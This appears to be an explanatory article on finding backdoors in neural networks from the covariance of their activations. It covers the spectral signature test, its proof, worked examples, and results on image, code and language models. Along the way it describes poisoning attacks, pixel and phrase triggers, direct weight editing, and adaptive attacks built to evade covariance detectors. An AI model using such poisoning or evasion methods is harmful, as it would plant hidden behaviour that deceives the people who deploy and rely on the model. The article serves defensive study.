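# Detecting Neural Network Backdoors from the Covariance of Activations

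## What is a backdoor, and what might it leave in a network's activations?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a trained neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker, such as a pattern of pixels or a phrase. Testing the network's accuracy on ordinary data does not reveal the backdoor, because the network behaves normally without the trigger. One family of detectors uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally between input and output. These detectors compute the activations' covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together, and examine its eigenvalues and eigenvectors for traces of a backdoor.

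### How an attacker installs a backdoor

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, took photographs of trucks, set a single pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour, labelled the results "deer" and put 250 of them into the training set. Training examples altered to teach a model a backdoor are called poisoned examples. The network trained on the mixture still classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly. That is normal for its design. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measured 92.67% after training on clean data alone. But when test images had the altered pixel, the network classified 89% of them as deer. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker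 wanted.

The rate fell to 63% with 125 poisoned examples and rose to 94% with 500. Hayase and colleagues also tested a three-pixel version, in which each poisoned example had one of the pixels and each test image had all three. The rate in that version was 99% with 500 poisoned examples.

The poisoned fraction, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of examples in the set under test. Of the 5,250 images labelled "deer", 250 are poisoned, so ε is 4.8%. Hayase and colleagues divide by the number of clean images instead, so they report 5% for this set, and their 10% corresponds to an ε of 9.1%.

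Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the standard attack in *BadNets*, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included stop signs with a small sticker and the label "speed limit". With each of three sticker designs, the detector mistook more than 90% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little for a validation test to catch.

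Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that the recipe still works on CIFAR-10. They got 100% attack success with 94.5% clean accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a clean network. Attack success stayed at 100% when they cut the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3%.

Triggers vary widely. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, describes patches that work only on one class of image or only at one place in the picture, and photo filters that tint the whole image. In text, a trigger can be a short phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor from its original training. Nine Latin tokens (words or pieces of words) make it switch from English to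 French.

Some backdoors don't need poisoned examples. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly to add the behaviour. Tajalli and colleagues tested one such attack, DFBA, and measured a 100% attack success rate. Searching the training data cannot reveal this kind of backdoor, because the data contain no trace of it.

The definition does not always separate backdoors clearly from other faults. Reese and colleagues point out that if a network consistently misclassifies some category, it can be hard to say whether someone planted a trojan or trained the network badly. Adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker crafts to fool a network nobody has tampered with, cause much the same outward behaviour. Such faults caused false alarms in the TrojAI detectors throughout the programme.

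### Activation vectors and their covariance

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Gu and colleagues write this as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The result, $a_i$, is the layer's activation vector for that input, a list of d numbers. The layer that Hayase and colleagues examined in the truck-and-deer network has d = 4,096, but d = 2 is enough to show the arithmetic.

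Suppose four clean photographs of deer give the activation vectors (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Their mean is (2, 2). The variance of the first number, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is 1, and so is the variance of the second. The covariance of the two numbers is the average product of their signed distances from the mean. The four products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the covariance is 0. The covariance matrix collects these values, with the variances on the diagonal:

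$$\Sigma_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out. Now add a poisoned truck at (5, 6). The mean moves to (2.6, 2.8), and the matrix for all five images becomes

$$\Sigma_{\text{all}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.24 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 3.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a covariance matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying this matrix by (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.88, 3.84), which is 4.8 times (0.6, 0.8), so (0.6, 0.8) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.8. The other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to it and has eigenvalue 0.8. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so the images differ most along the top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

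| Image | Activation vector | Position along the top eigenvector, from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean deer | (1, 1) | −2.4 |
| Clean deer | (1, 3) | −0.8 |
| Clean deer | (3, 1) | −1.2 |
| Clean deer | (3, 3) | 0.4 |
| Poisoned truck | (5, 6) | 4.0 |

The step from the clean mean to the truck is (3, 4), which points exactly along (0.6, 0.8). The calculation recovered that direction without any information about which of the five images was poisoned.

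### Why a trigger may add variance along one direction

The field rests on the idea that if a network learns a strong internal signal for the trigger, inputs that carry the trigger have activations shifted to one side of the others, which adds variance along one direction. Tran and colleagues proposed this idea and used it to build a test for poisoned training data. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the same effect as "a dominant outlier direction in the feature covariance structure".

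The size of the effect follows from two quantities. One is the poisoned fraction ε. The other is the mean shift Δ, the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned activation vector. Together they add a variance of

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

along the direction of Δ, and nothing at right angles to it. In the example, ε is 0.2 and the shift has length 5, so the addition is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4. The remaining 0.8 of the top eigenvalue comes from the spread of the clean images. At a poisoned fraction of 4.8%, as in the truck-and-deer attack, a shift of the same length would add only 1.13. Doubling the shift quadruples the added variance, whereas doubling a small poisoned fraction roughly doubles it.

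Real clean activations vary more in some directions than in others. Photographs of deer, for example, differ in pose, background and light. If one of these differences produces more variance than the trigger does, the top eigenvector points in the direction of that difference instead of the trigger's.

The word "spectral", common in this literature, usually refers to eigenvalues, because mathematicians call the set of a matrix's eigenvalues its spectrum. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, however, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) use "spectrum" to mean a histogram of activation values. They say they share the use of spectra with Tran and colleagues, although the two quantities have little in common beyond the name. Reese and colleagues call a trigger "spectral" when it works only in a particular colour.

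The backdoor plausibly leaves a strong signal in the activations because, during training, the altered pixel by itself is good evidence for the label "deer", so amplifying it reduces the training loss. When Tran and colleagues ran their test on the raw images, where the pixel is a tiny change, the signal was too weak to detect, but they could detect it in the network's later layers.

Gu and colleagues had already seen something similar in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks. Three groups of neurons there were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker left the other neurons unaffected. The three groups also mattered to the attack. After Gu and colleagues retrained one of the networks on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. When they multiplied the input weights of the three groups by 20 before retraining,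 these accuracies fell to 68.3% and 45.1%.

Stronger evidence comes from *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026), a study of image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. For each backdoored network, Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference between their activation vectors. Across 33 networks, adding this average difference to the activations of clean images made the network assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's class on average. Removing its direction from the weights cut the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor survived this removal in one case, a trigger blended into the whole image on one dataset.

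A single direction controls most of these backdoors, but Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to find it. A covariance test could miss this direction because the test relies on variance, and a direction can control the output without carrying much of the total variance.

Language models show a similar separation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate directions, on models with one and eight billion parameters. Some of these directions separated prompts with the trigger from control prompts almost perfectly. Switching off many of the best detectors rarely stopped the backdoor, but they are still useful for detecting it. In Gaperon-8B, the signal from the Latin phrase is at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, and a probe for the language of the text still classifies it as English well into the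 later layers. A defender who checked only the usual French direction would miss the signal. The covariance matrix covers all directions at once, though the trigger still has to stand out among them.

Ordinary training tends to give a backdoor a strong internal signal, but an attacker can deliberately weaken it. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks and found large activation differences for simple patches and blended patterns, but small ones for adaptive attacks, which are designed to keep triggered and clean inputs close together. Adaptive attacks are less reliable, however. One reached 92.2% success on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but only 3% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

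### What the defender wants to screen

A defender who trains a network on data collected from many sources wants to know which examples to throw out. The defender has the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, and can train a network on it to obtain activations. Hayase and colleagues assume the defender has no trusted clean data. The poisoned examples add variance to the activations, which the defender can look for one label at a time. According to NIST, cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it.

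Screening inputs at run time means judging each new input as it arrives, after the network has been trained and deployed. A single input has no covariance, so the defender computes the mean and covariance of activations on trusted clean data and measures how unusual the new input's activation vector is by comparison. Other run-time methods don't use covariance. STRIP, for instance, overlays the input with other images and checks whether the prediction becomes less certain, on the theory that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Pasini and colleagues object that repeated checks of this sort slow down a deployed system.

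Defenders often need to decide whether a whole model is safe to use. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on this case because organisations get models from vendors and public repositories, with little or no view of the training data. The defender has the weights and perhaps some clean inputs, but no input with the trigger. This makes ε zero, so the added variance on which the other two kinds of screening rely is also zero, however far the trigger would move an activation vector. Any trace must be in the weights or in some change that the backdoor made to the activations of clean inputs.

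A reference model makes such changes easier to see. The method of Pasini and colleagues requires a trusted earlier version of the same network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores how fine-tuning (further training on new data) changed a language model's weights. Its detector uses the highest score among a separate set of clean models as the threshold for flagging a backdoor. The detector caught every backdoor in the paper's tests, though for one of the three model families the threshold depended on a single clean model.

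Sometimes the defender has only the network's weights. Karayalçin and colleagues propose a check for vision transformers that uses only the weights and is aimed at triggers spread thinly across the image. In the TrojAI programme, weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models for which the teams had reference sets, but it was much less effective on large models.

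## How does the spectral signature test find poisoned training examples?

The spectral signature test of Tran and colleagues ranks the training examples under each label by how far their activations lie from the average along the top eigenvector. The defender then discards the highest-ranked examples and trains a new network on the rest. The defender needs an upper limit on how many examples the attacker could have poisoned, but no clean data or knowledge of the trigger.

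### The procedure

1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poisoned examples.
2. Choose a layer. For one label, compute the activation vector $a_i$ of each of its n examples.
3. Subtract the mean activation vector $\bar a$ from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of an n-by-d matrix M.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v of M. This is the top eigenvector of the activation covariance, and the square of its singular value, divided by n, is the eigenvalue.
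5. Give each example the outlier score
$$\tau_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed upper limit on poisoned examples.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

In the five-image example of the previous section, the poisoned truck lies 4.0 from the mean along the top eigenvector, so its score is 4.0² = 16. The highest score among the clean deer is 5.76. Squaring is necessary because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If v is a top eigenvector, then so is −v, and the poisoned examples could fall on either side of zero.

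The extra half in step 6 allows for clean examples that happen to score highly, but it also discards some good data. With a limit of 500 poisoned examples, the procedure removes 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean. It removes far fewer clean images if the defender already knows which label the attacker chose. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) reports that Tran and colleagues assumed this knowledge in their evaluation.

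The number of images removed does not depend on their scores. The procedure removes just as many images from a clean dataset, so it cannot be used to determine whether a backdoor exists.

Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of each activation vector and its projection on a random direction. The lengths of clean and poisoned vectors differed somewhat but overlapped heavily, and neither score separated the groups well enough to be useful.

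### The covariance of a mixture

The test relies on an identity for the covariance of two mixed groups. Write $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$ for the average activation vectors of the two groups, and Δ for the step from the first to the second. A fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, so the overall mean is

$$\mu = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\mu_{\text{poison}} = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\Delta.$$

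The clean average therefore lies at −εΔ from the overall mean, and the poisoned average at (1−ε)Δ. Around the overall mean, the clean examples have their own covariance plus a term for this offset, $\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$. Here $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is the d-by-d matrix of products of the entries of Δ. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a group's own mean average to zero. For the poisoned examples the result is $\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$. Weighting the two by their shares gives

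$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

since $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

This holds exactly, whatever the shape of the two groups. The first two terms are the ordinary spread within each group, and the last term gives the added variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ from the previous section. If the last term is large enough compared with the first two, the top eigenvector must point roughly along Δ.

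### How large a shift is enough

Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned examples ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t nearly divides them along the top eigenvector v. Less than a fraction ε of the clean examples may lie further than t from the overall mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples may lie closer than t. For a label with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples, ε is 1/11, so at most 454 clean examples may lie beyond the threshold and at most 45 poisoned examples within it.

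This property allows almost half of the examples beyond the threshold t to be clean, and in the worst case those clean examples could have the highest scores. To be certain of removing everything beyond t, a defender would have to remove about 2ε of the data rather than 1.5ε.

Their Lemma 3.1 gives a condition for separability. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then the groups are ε-spectrally separable if

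$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

So if the attacker poisons a quarter as many examples, the shift must be about twice as long for the lemma to apply.

The proof first shows that v points roughly along Δ. By the mixture identity, the variance in the direction of Δ is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, and the variance along v is at least as large because v is the top eigenvector. But the variance along v is also at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$. Putting the two together,

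$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

If the lemma's condition holds and ε is below one half, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. The angle between v and Δ is then at most about 35 degrees, and the two averages are at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along v.

The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. At most a fraction ε of each group lies further than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from that group's mean along v. If the two means are far enough apart, a threshold between them separates the groups, except for at most that fraction of each.

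There is a slip in this part of the published proof. The score measures distance from the overall mean, and along v the clean average is at distance $\varepsilon|v\cdot\Delta|$ from it, while the poisoned average is at distance $(1-\varepsilon)|v\cdot\Delta|$. The gap between these distances is $(1-2\varepsilon)|v\cdot\Delta|$, but Tran and colleagues leave out the factor 1−2ε. With the factor restored, the same argument requires

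$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \left(\frac{4}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The bracket is close to 5 when ε is tiny, just under 6 at 5% and about 7.1 at 9.1%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The slip matters little at the poisoning rates in their experiments, and they say they chose the constants somewhat arbitrarily. They also prove a finite-sample version, with 10 in place of 6, for a defender who has to estimate the covariance from limited data.

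### A worked example with poisoned cars

Tran and colleagues published enough numbers for two of their attacks to check the identity against a real network. They labelled cars with a brown pixel as cats in one attack and planes with a grey pixel as birds in the other. They report that 5% poisoning was too little to install these two backdoors fully but that 10% was enough, so the calculation below assumes 500 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones.

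Adding the poisoned cars moved the mean activation vector of the cat label by 7.343. The mean moves by εΔ, so with ε = 1/11 the length of Δ is 7.343 × 11, or about 80.8. The added variance is then (1/11) × (10/11) × 80.8², or about 539. The top singular value was 1,016.9 for the clean cats and 1,883.9 for the mixture. Squaring each value and dividing by the number of images, 5,000 and 5,500 respectively, gives top eigenvalues of 207 and 645.

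| | Cars labelled "cat" | Planes labelled "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue, clean images only | 207 | 285 |
| Length of Δ | 80.8 | 68.1 |
| Variance added by the shift | 539 | 384 |
| Top eigenvalue, clean and poisoned | 645 | 473 |
| Second eigenvalue, clean and poisoned | 193 | 265 |
| Squared length of Δ | 6,520 | 4,640 |
| Squared length that Lemma 3.1 requires | at least 13,650 | at least 18,830 |

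These numbers fit the identity. The top eigenvalue of 645 is more than the 539 that the shift contributes, and the ordinary spread of the images accounts for the rest. The second eigenvalue, 193, is close to 10/11 of the clean cats' top eigenvalue, as expected if the cats' largest natural variation now ranks second. The numbers are also consistent with the assumption of 500 poisoned images. With only 250, the same movement of the mean would imply an added variance of 1,078, which is more than the top eigenvalue would be, 676.

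Neither attack meets the condition of Lemma 3.1. The bound σ² must be at least as large as the clean top eigenvalue, so for the cars $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ is at least 6 × 207 × 11 ≈ 13,650. The squared shift for the cars is less than half of that, and for the planes it is about a quarter of what the lemma requires.

The test worked anyway, removing all 500 poisoned cars and 493 of the 500 poisoned planes in what appear to be the same two runs. The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is so strict because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. If v points along Δ, the poisoned cars lie on average 73 from the overall mean and the clean cats 7. A threshold halfway between is 33 beyond the cats' average, or 2.3 times their standard deviation of at most 14.4. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 19% of the cats to lie that far out, compared with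 about 2% for a bell curve.

A defender could not have made this calculation in advance, though, because finding Δ requires knowing which images are poisoned.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on a ResNet, a common design for image networks. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes, in various colours and positions. They installed each backdoor once with 250 poisoned images and once with 500, which they call 5% and 10%. They took activations from the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the output, because the test removed the most poisoned images there on average. Many other late layers also worked.

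| Target label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

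The test removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. When there were 500 poisoned images, it never missed more than 7. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 1.5 percentage points more often than it did on a clean network, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

In its worst run, the test left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the data, but attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Evidently, 57 images were too few to install the backdoor again. The test can therefore remove a backdoor without finding every poisoned example, as long as too few remain for the attack to work.

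The poisoned images that the test missed were mostly from weak backdoors. Among the runs with 250 poisoned images, the test missed more than one image in five runs, and the attack success rate in all five was initially below 90%. This fits the idea that the signature comes from what the network has learned about the trigger. Hayase and colleagues, who call the test the "PCA defense", likewise say that it works when there are enough poisoned examples.

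The results on VGG, an older network design, were similar. Tran and colleagues tested VGG only at the 10% rate, or 500 poisoned images, because 250 often failed to install the backdoor. The test left at most 23 of the 500 in the training set.

Data augmentation randomly flips and shifts training images, which moves the trigger around. This movement does not explain why the test fails on raw images, because the test still could not detect the trigger when Tran and colleagues turned augmentation off.

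To make the clean data more varied, they also merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The test removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they reversed the attack and labelled poisoned pets as cars, the test left at most 6 poisoned images. Attack success after retraining was 0.3% or less throughout.

This did not satisfy every reviewer of Tran and colleagues' conference paper. One complained that a single dataset and network design was too little to support a general claim, and was still unconvinced after the authors replied. The reviewer wanted to see labels that contain clearly distinct groups, such as "mammals" with bears, dogs and cats, and clean outliers that might get high scores. Two reviewers also pointed out that nobody had tested an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to avoid it. The published paper includes the VGG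 runs and the "pets" label, but all of its results are still on CIFAR-10 and none involve such an attacker.

The "pets" experiment is a fairly mild test of mixed labels, because a network can recognise "pets" without keeping cats and dogs far apart in its late layers. If a distinct subgroup of clean images added more variance than the trigger did, the spectral signature test would discard that subgroup first.

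### What happens when half the label is poisoned

More poisoned examples make the signature stronger only up to a point. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested the original score on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

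On CIFAR-10, Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set and gave all the poisoned images the same label, so they made up 9%, 33% and 50% of the images with that label. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 to 0.545, while attack success rose from 91.7% to 97.2%.

Some of this fall is an artefact of Tamang converting each score to a rank within its label before pooling the labels. When a third of a label is poisoned, many of the poisoned images must get middling ranks, so even a perfect test would reach an AUROC of only about 0.85. Estimating the AUROC for the target label alone from the pooled results gives roughly 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58. On the X-rays, where at most 28% of the target label was poisoned, the same correction gives 0.99 or better at every poisoning rate.

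The factor 1−2ε may explain the sharp collapse at 50%, which Tamang leaves unexplained. When half of the examples are poisoned, the overall mean lies exactly midway between the two groups, so they differ only in which side of it they are on, and squaring the projection removes that difference. The score then cannot be used to distinguish them, even if the groups are far apart and the top eigenvector points along Δ. When more than half are poisoned, the clean examples have the higher scores and the procedure removes them first.

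The test therefore assumes that poisoned examples are a clear minority of the examples with their label. An attacker who poisons only a small share of a large dataset can still break this assumption by targeting a rare label.

### Choosing the layer and the number of eigenvectors

Most of what researchers know about configuring the test comes from networks that process source code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained networks to suggest a name for a piece of code. Their triggers were lines of code that never run, such as an "if" statement whose condition is always false. They had to change the test in several ways, including computing a single covariance for the entire dataset, because the outputs are sequences of words instead of a fixed set of labels.

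The test also needs a suitable layer, and in one experiment that layer differed between two networks. The experiment used a fixed trigger in 1% of the Java data and compared the output of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the code, with the context vectors that the network computes as it writes each word of the name. In a network that reads code as a plain sequence, the test found 99.6% of the poisoned examples from the encoder output and none from the context vectors. In code2seq, which reads code as a set of paths through its syntax tree, the test found none from the encoder output and 64.5% from the context vectors.

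Their third change was to the score. Instead of one eigenvector they used the top k, and scored each example by the length of its projection onto all of them:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v_j\big)^2}.$$

They argued that a trigger made of varied code, unlike a single-pixel trigger, may spread over several directions, and they chose k = 10. Later studies of code models adopted this value.

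In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) examined whether that default is a good one. They poisoned the training data for a network that summarizes Python functions, so that any function with the trigger got a summary saying that it loads safely from disk. They tried three types of trigger at three poisoning rates, and all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. They ran 28 versions of the test against each attack, varying the number of eigenvectors, the model that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%).

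By their count, the default was not the best choice for six of the nine attacks, and the best version lowered attack success after retraining by an average of 41.67 percentage points. But their results show a lower success rate in only five of these six cases, and the gains are uneven. Against randomly varied dead code at a 5% poisoning rate, attack success was 100% with the default and 4.29% with the best version. At a 10% rate, it was 100% with the default and 99.02% with the best version, so effectively no version worked.

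The number of eigenvectors mattered most when poisoning was rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attack success after retraining averaged 97.8% with one to three eigenvectors and 10.8% with ten or more. With so few poisoned examples, the trigger's direction may rank well below the top eigenvectors, but a score that uses many eigenvectors can still include it.

Le and colleagues recommend using few eigenvectors at higher poisoning rates, but their evidence is weak. With 5% of the data poisoned, average attack success was 75.9% with few eigenvectors and 82.2% with many. At 10%, it was 90.1% and 91.7%. These differences are smaller than their reported uncertainty. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78.4% to 67.3%. Neither source of activations was better against all three types of trigger.

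A smaller trial on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code with 1.5 billion parameters, gave mixed results at a 1% poisoning rate. Using 50 eigenvectors instead of 10 halved attack success for two types of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. Attack success stayed at 100% when the trigger was a fixed piece of dead code.

Most studies judge the test by its recall, the share of poisoned examples it removes, because measuring recall doesn't require retraining the network. But recall's correlation with the actual reduction in attack success was only 0.31. The share of the remaining data that is clean correlated much more strongly, at 0.76. For example, if 10% of the data is poisoned and the test removes 90% of the poisoned examples, about 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned. In these experiments, that was enough for 100% attack success. On CIFAR-10, the run that left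 57 poisoned images had a recall of only 77% but still removed the backdoor.

A defender can't directly copy the best settings in this study, because Le and colleagues found them by measuring attack success, which requires the trigger. The right number of eigenvectors also depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. It is probably safest to use more than one eigenvector when poisoning may be rare, and to try several layers.

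### Use in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants (clients) train a shared network on their own data and send only the updated weights to a central server. The server never sees the data, so it cannot run the spectral signature test. *SCRUB-FL* has each client run the test locally, one label at a time.

This version of the score is the unsquared projection. A client flags an image if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for its label. The client also runs activation clustering, which divides each label's activation vectors into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious. An image counts as suspicious if either method selects it.

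The client uses these images to train a small generator, a network that produces similar images, and sends the generator's weights to the server. The server averages the generators and uses the result to make images that should resemble triggered ones. Once the shared network is trained, the server trains it further to give every class equal probability on the generated images and to keep classifying 500 clean images correctly.

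In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% to 40% malicious clients, this defense cut attack success from 98.4% to 4.0% on average, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. Without the spectral score, attack success averaged 5.8% and accuracy 70.7% over the nine conditions. Without the clustering, the averages were 5.3% and 77.0%. The spectral score seems to help mainly by protecting accuracy, though the paper's text and table give different accuracies for one of the conditions tested without the score.

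It is less clear whether the score found the poisoned images, because *SCRUB-FL* measures the accuracy and attack success of the final network, not how many of the flagged images were poisoned. The one-sided threshold could miss poisoned images, since the sign of v is arbitrary and the formulas do not fix it, so these images could just as well score below the average. The poisoned images may also have been too common to be outliers. Each malicious client put the trigger on 30% of its data. If a client had ten equally common classes and gave all of the triggered images the same label, that label would contain three poisoned images for every clean one, making the clean images the outliers. The classes in the experiments were unevenly distributed, so the poisoned share would have varied from client to client.

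The method also depends on malicious clients honestly running the test and training the generator on the data they have poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* assumes they will, arguing that clients who deviated from the protocol would risk exclusion.

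## How many examples are needed before a backdoor stands out from noise?

Random noise also produces directions of high variance. The top eigenvector of a sample covariance matrix is the direction in which those particular examples vary most, so its eigenvalue exceeds the true variance even when every example is clean. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, predicts the size of this excess. We can use this prediction to calculate how many examples a covariance test needs, or how long the mean shift Δ must be when the number of examples is fixed.

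The calculation requires a null model, which is a description of clean activations to compare an eigenvalue against. The simplest null model is independent noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. In real networks, the variance of clean activations differs greatly between directions, as the next section explains, so the numbers below describe a favourable case.

### The eigenvalues of pure noise

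Under this null model, every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is σ². The sample eigenvalues would all equal σ² too if the defender had unlimited data. With n examples in d dimensions they spread out, and the width of the spread depends on the dimension ratio γ = d/n. When n and d are both large, the eigenvalues fill the range between

$$\lambda_- = \sigma^2(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = \sigma^2(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2.$$

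This range is the bulk. With 100 examples per dimension it runs from 0.81σ² to 1.21σ². With one example per dimension it runs from 0 to 4σ², so pure noise can have four times the true variance along its top eigenvector. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. Within the bulk, the density of the eigenvalues follows the Marchenko–Pastur law:

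$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}.$$

Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, a set of lecture notes, derives the law from the function G(z), the average of 1/(z − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. Removing one row from a large data matrix changes this average very little. By comparing the matrix with and without the row, Baron obtains two equations,

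$$G = \frac{1}{z-\sigma^2 D}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\sigma^2 G}.$$

Eliminating D gives a quadratic equation for G with discriminant (z − λ₊)(z − λ₋). The discriminant is negative between the edges λ₋ and λ₊, so G has an imaginary part there, and the density of eigenvalues is proportional to that imaginary part.

### When a spike leaves the bulk

Poisoned examples add a variance of ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along the direction of Δ. It is convenient to write this addition as θσ², so that θ measures the spike in units of the noise. Baron shows that an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk must satisfy

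$$G(\lambda)\,D(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\theta\sigma^2}.$$

Above the bulk, the product GD is largest at the upper edge, where it equals 1/(√γ σ²), and it falls towards zero further out. The equation therefore has a solution only if θ is greater than √γ. In that case the largest sample eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_1 = \sigma^2(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right).$$

If θ is √γ or less, the largest eigenvalue stays at the upper edge of the bulk, as it would for clean data.

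This threshold is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, they proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that it also holds for real data. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein (2004) proved that it does, whether or not the data are Gaussian, provided that the noise has a finite fourth moment.

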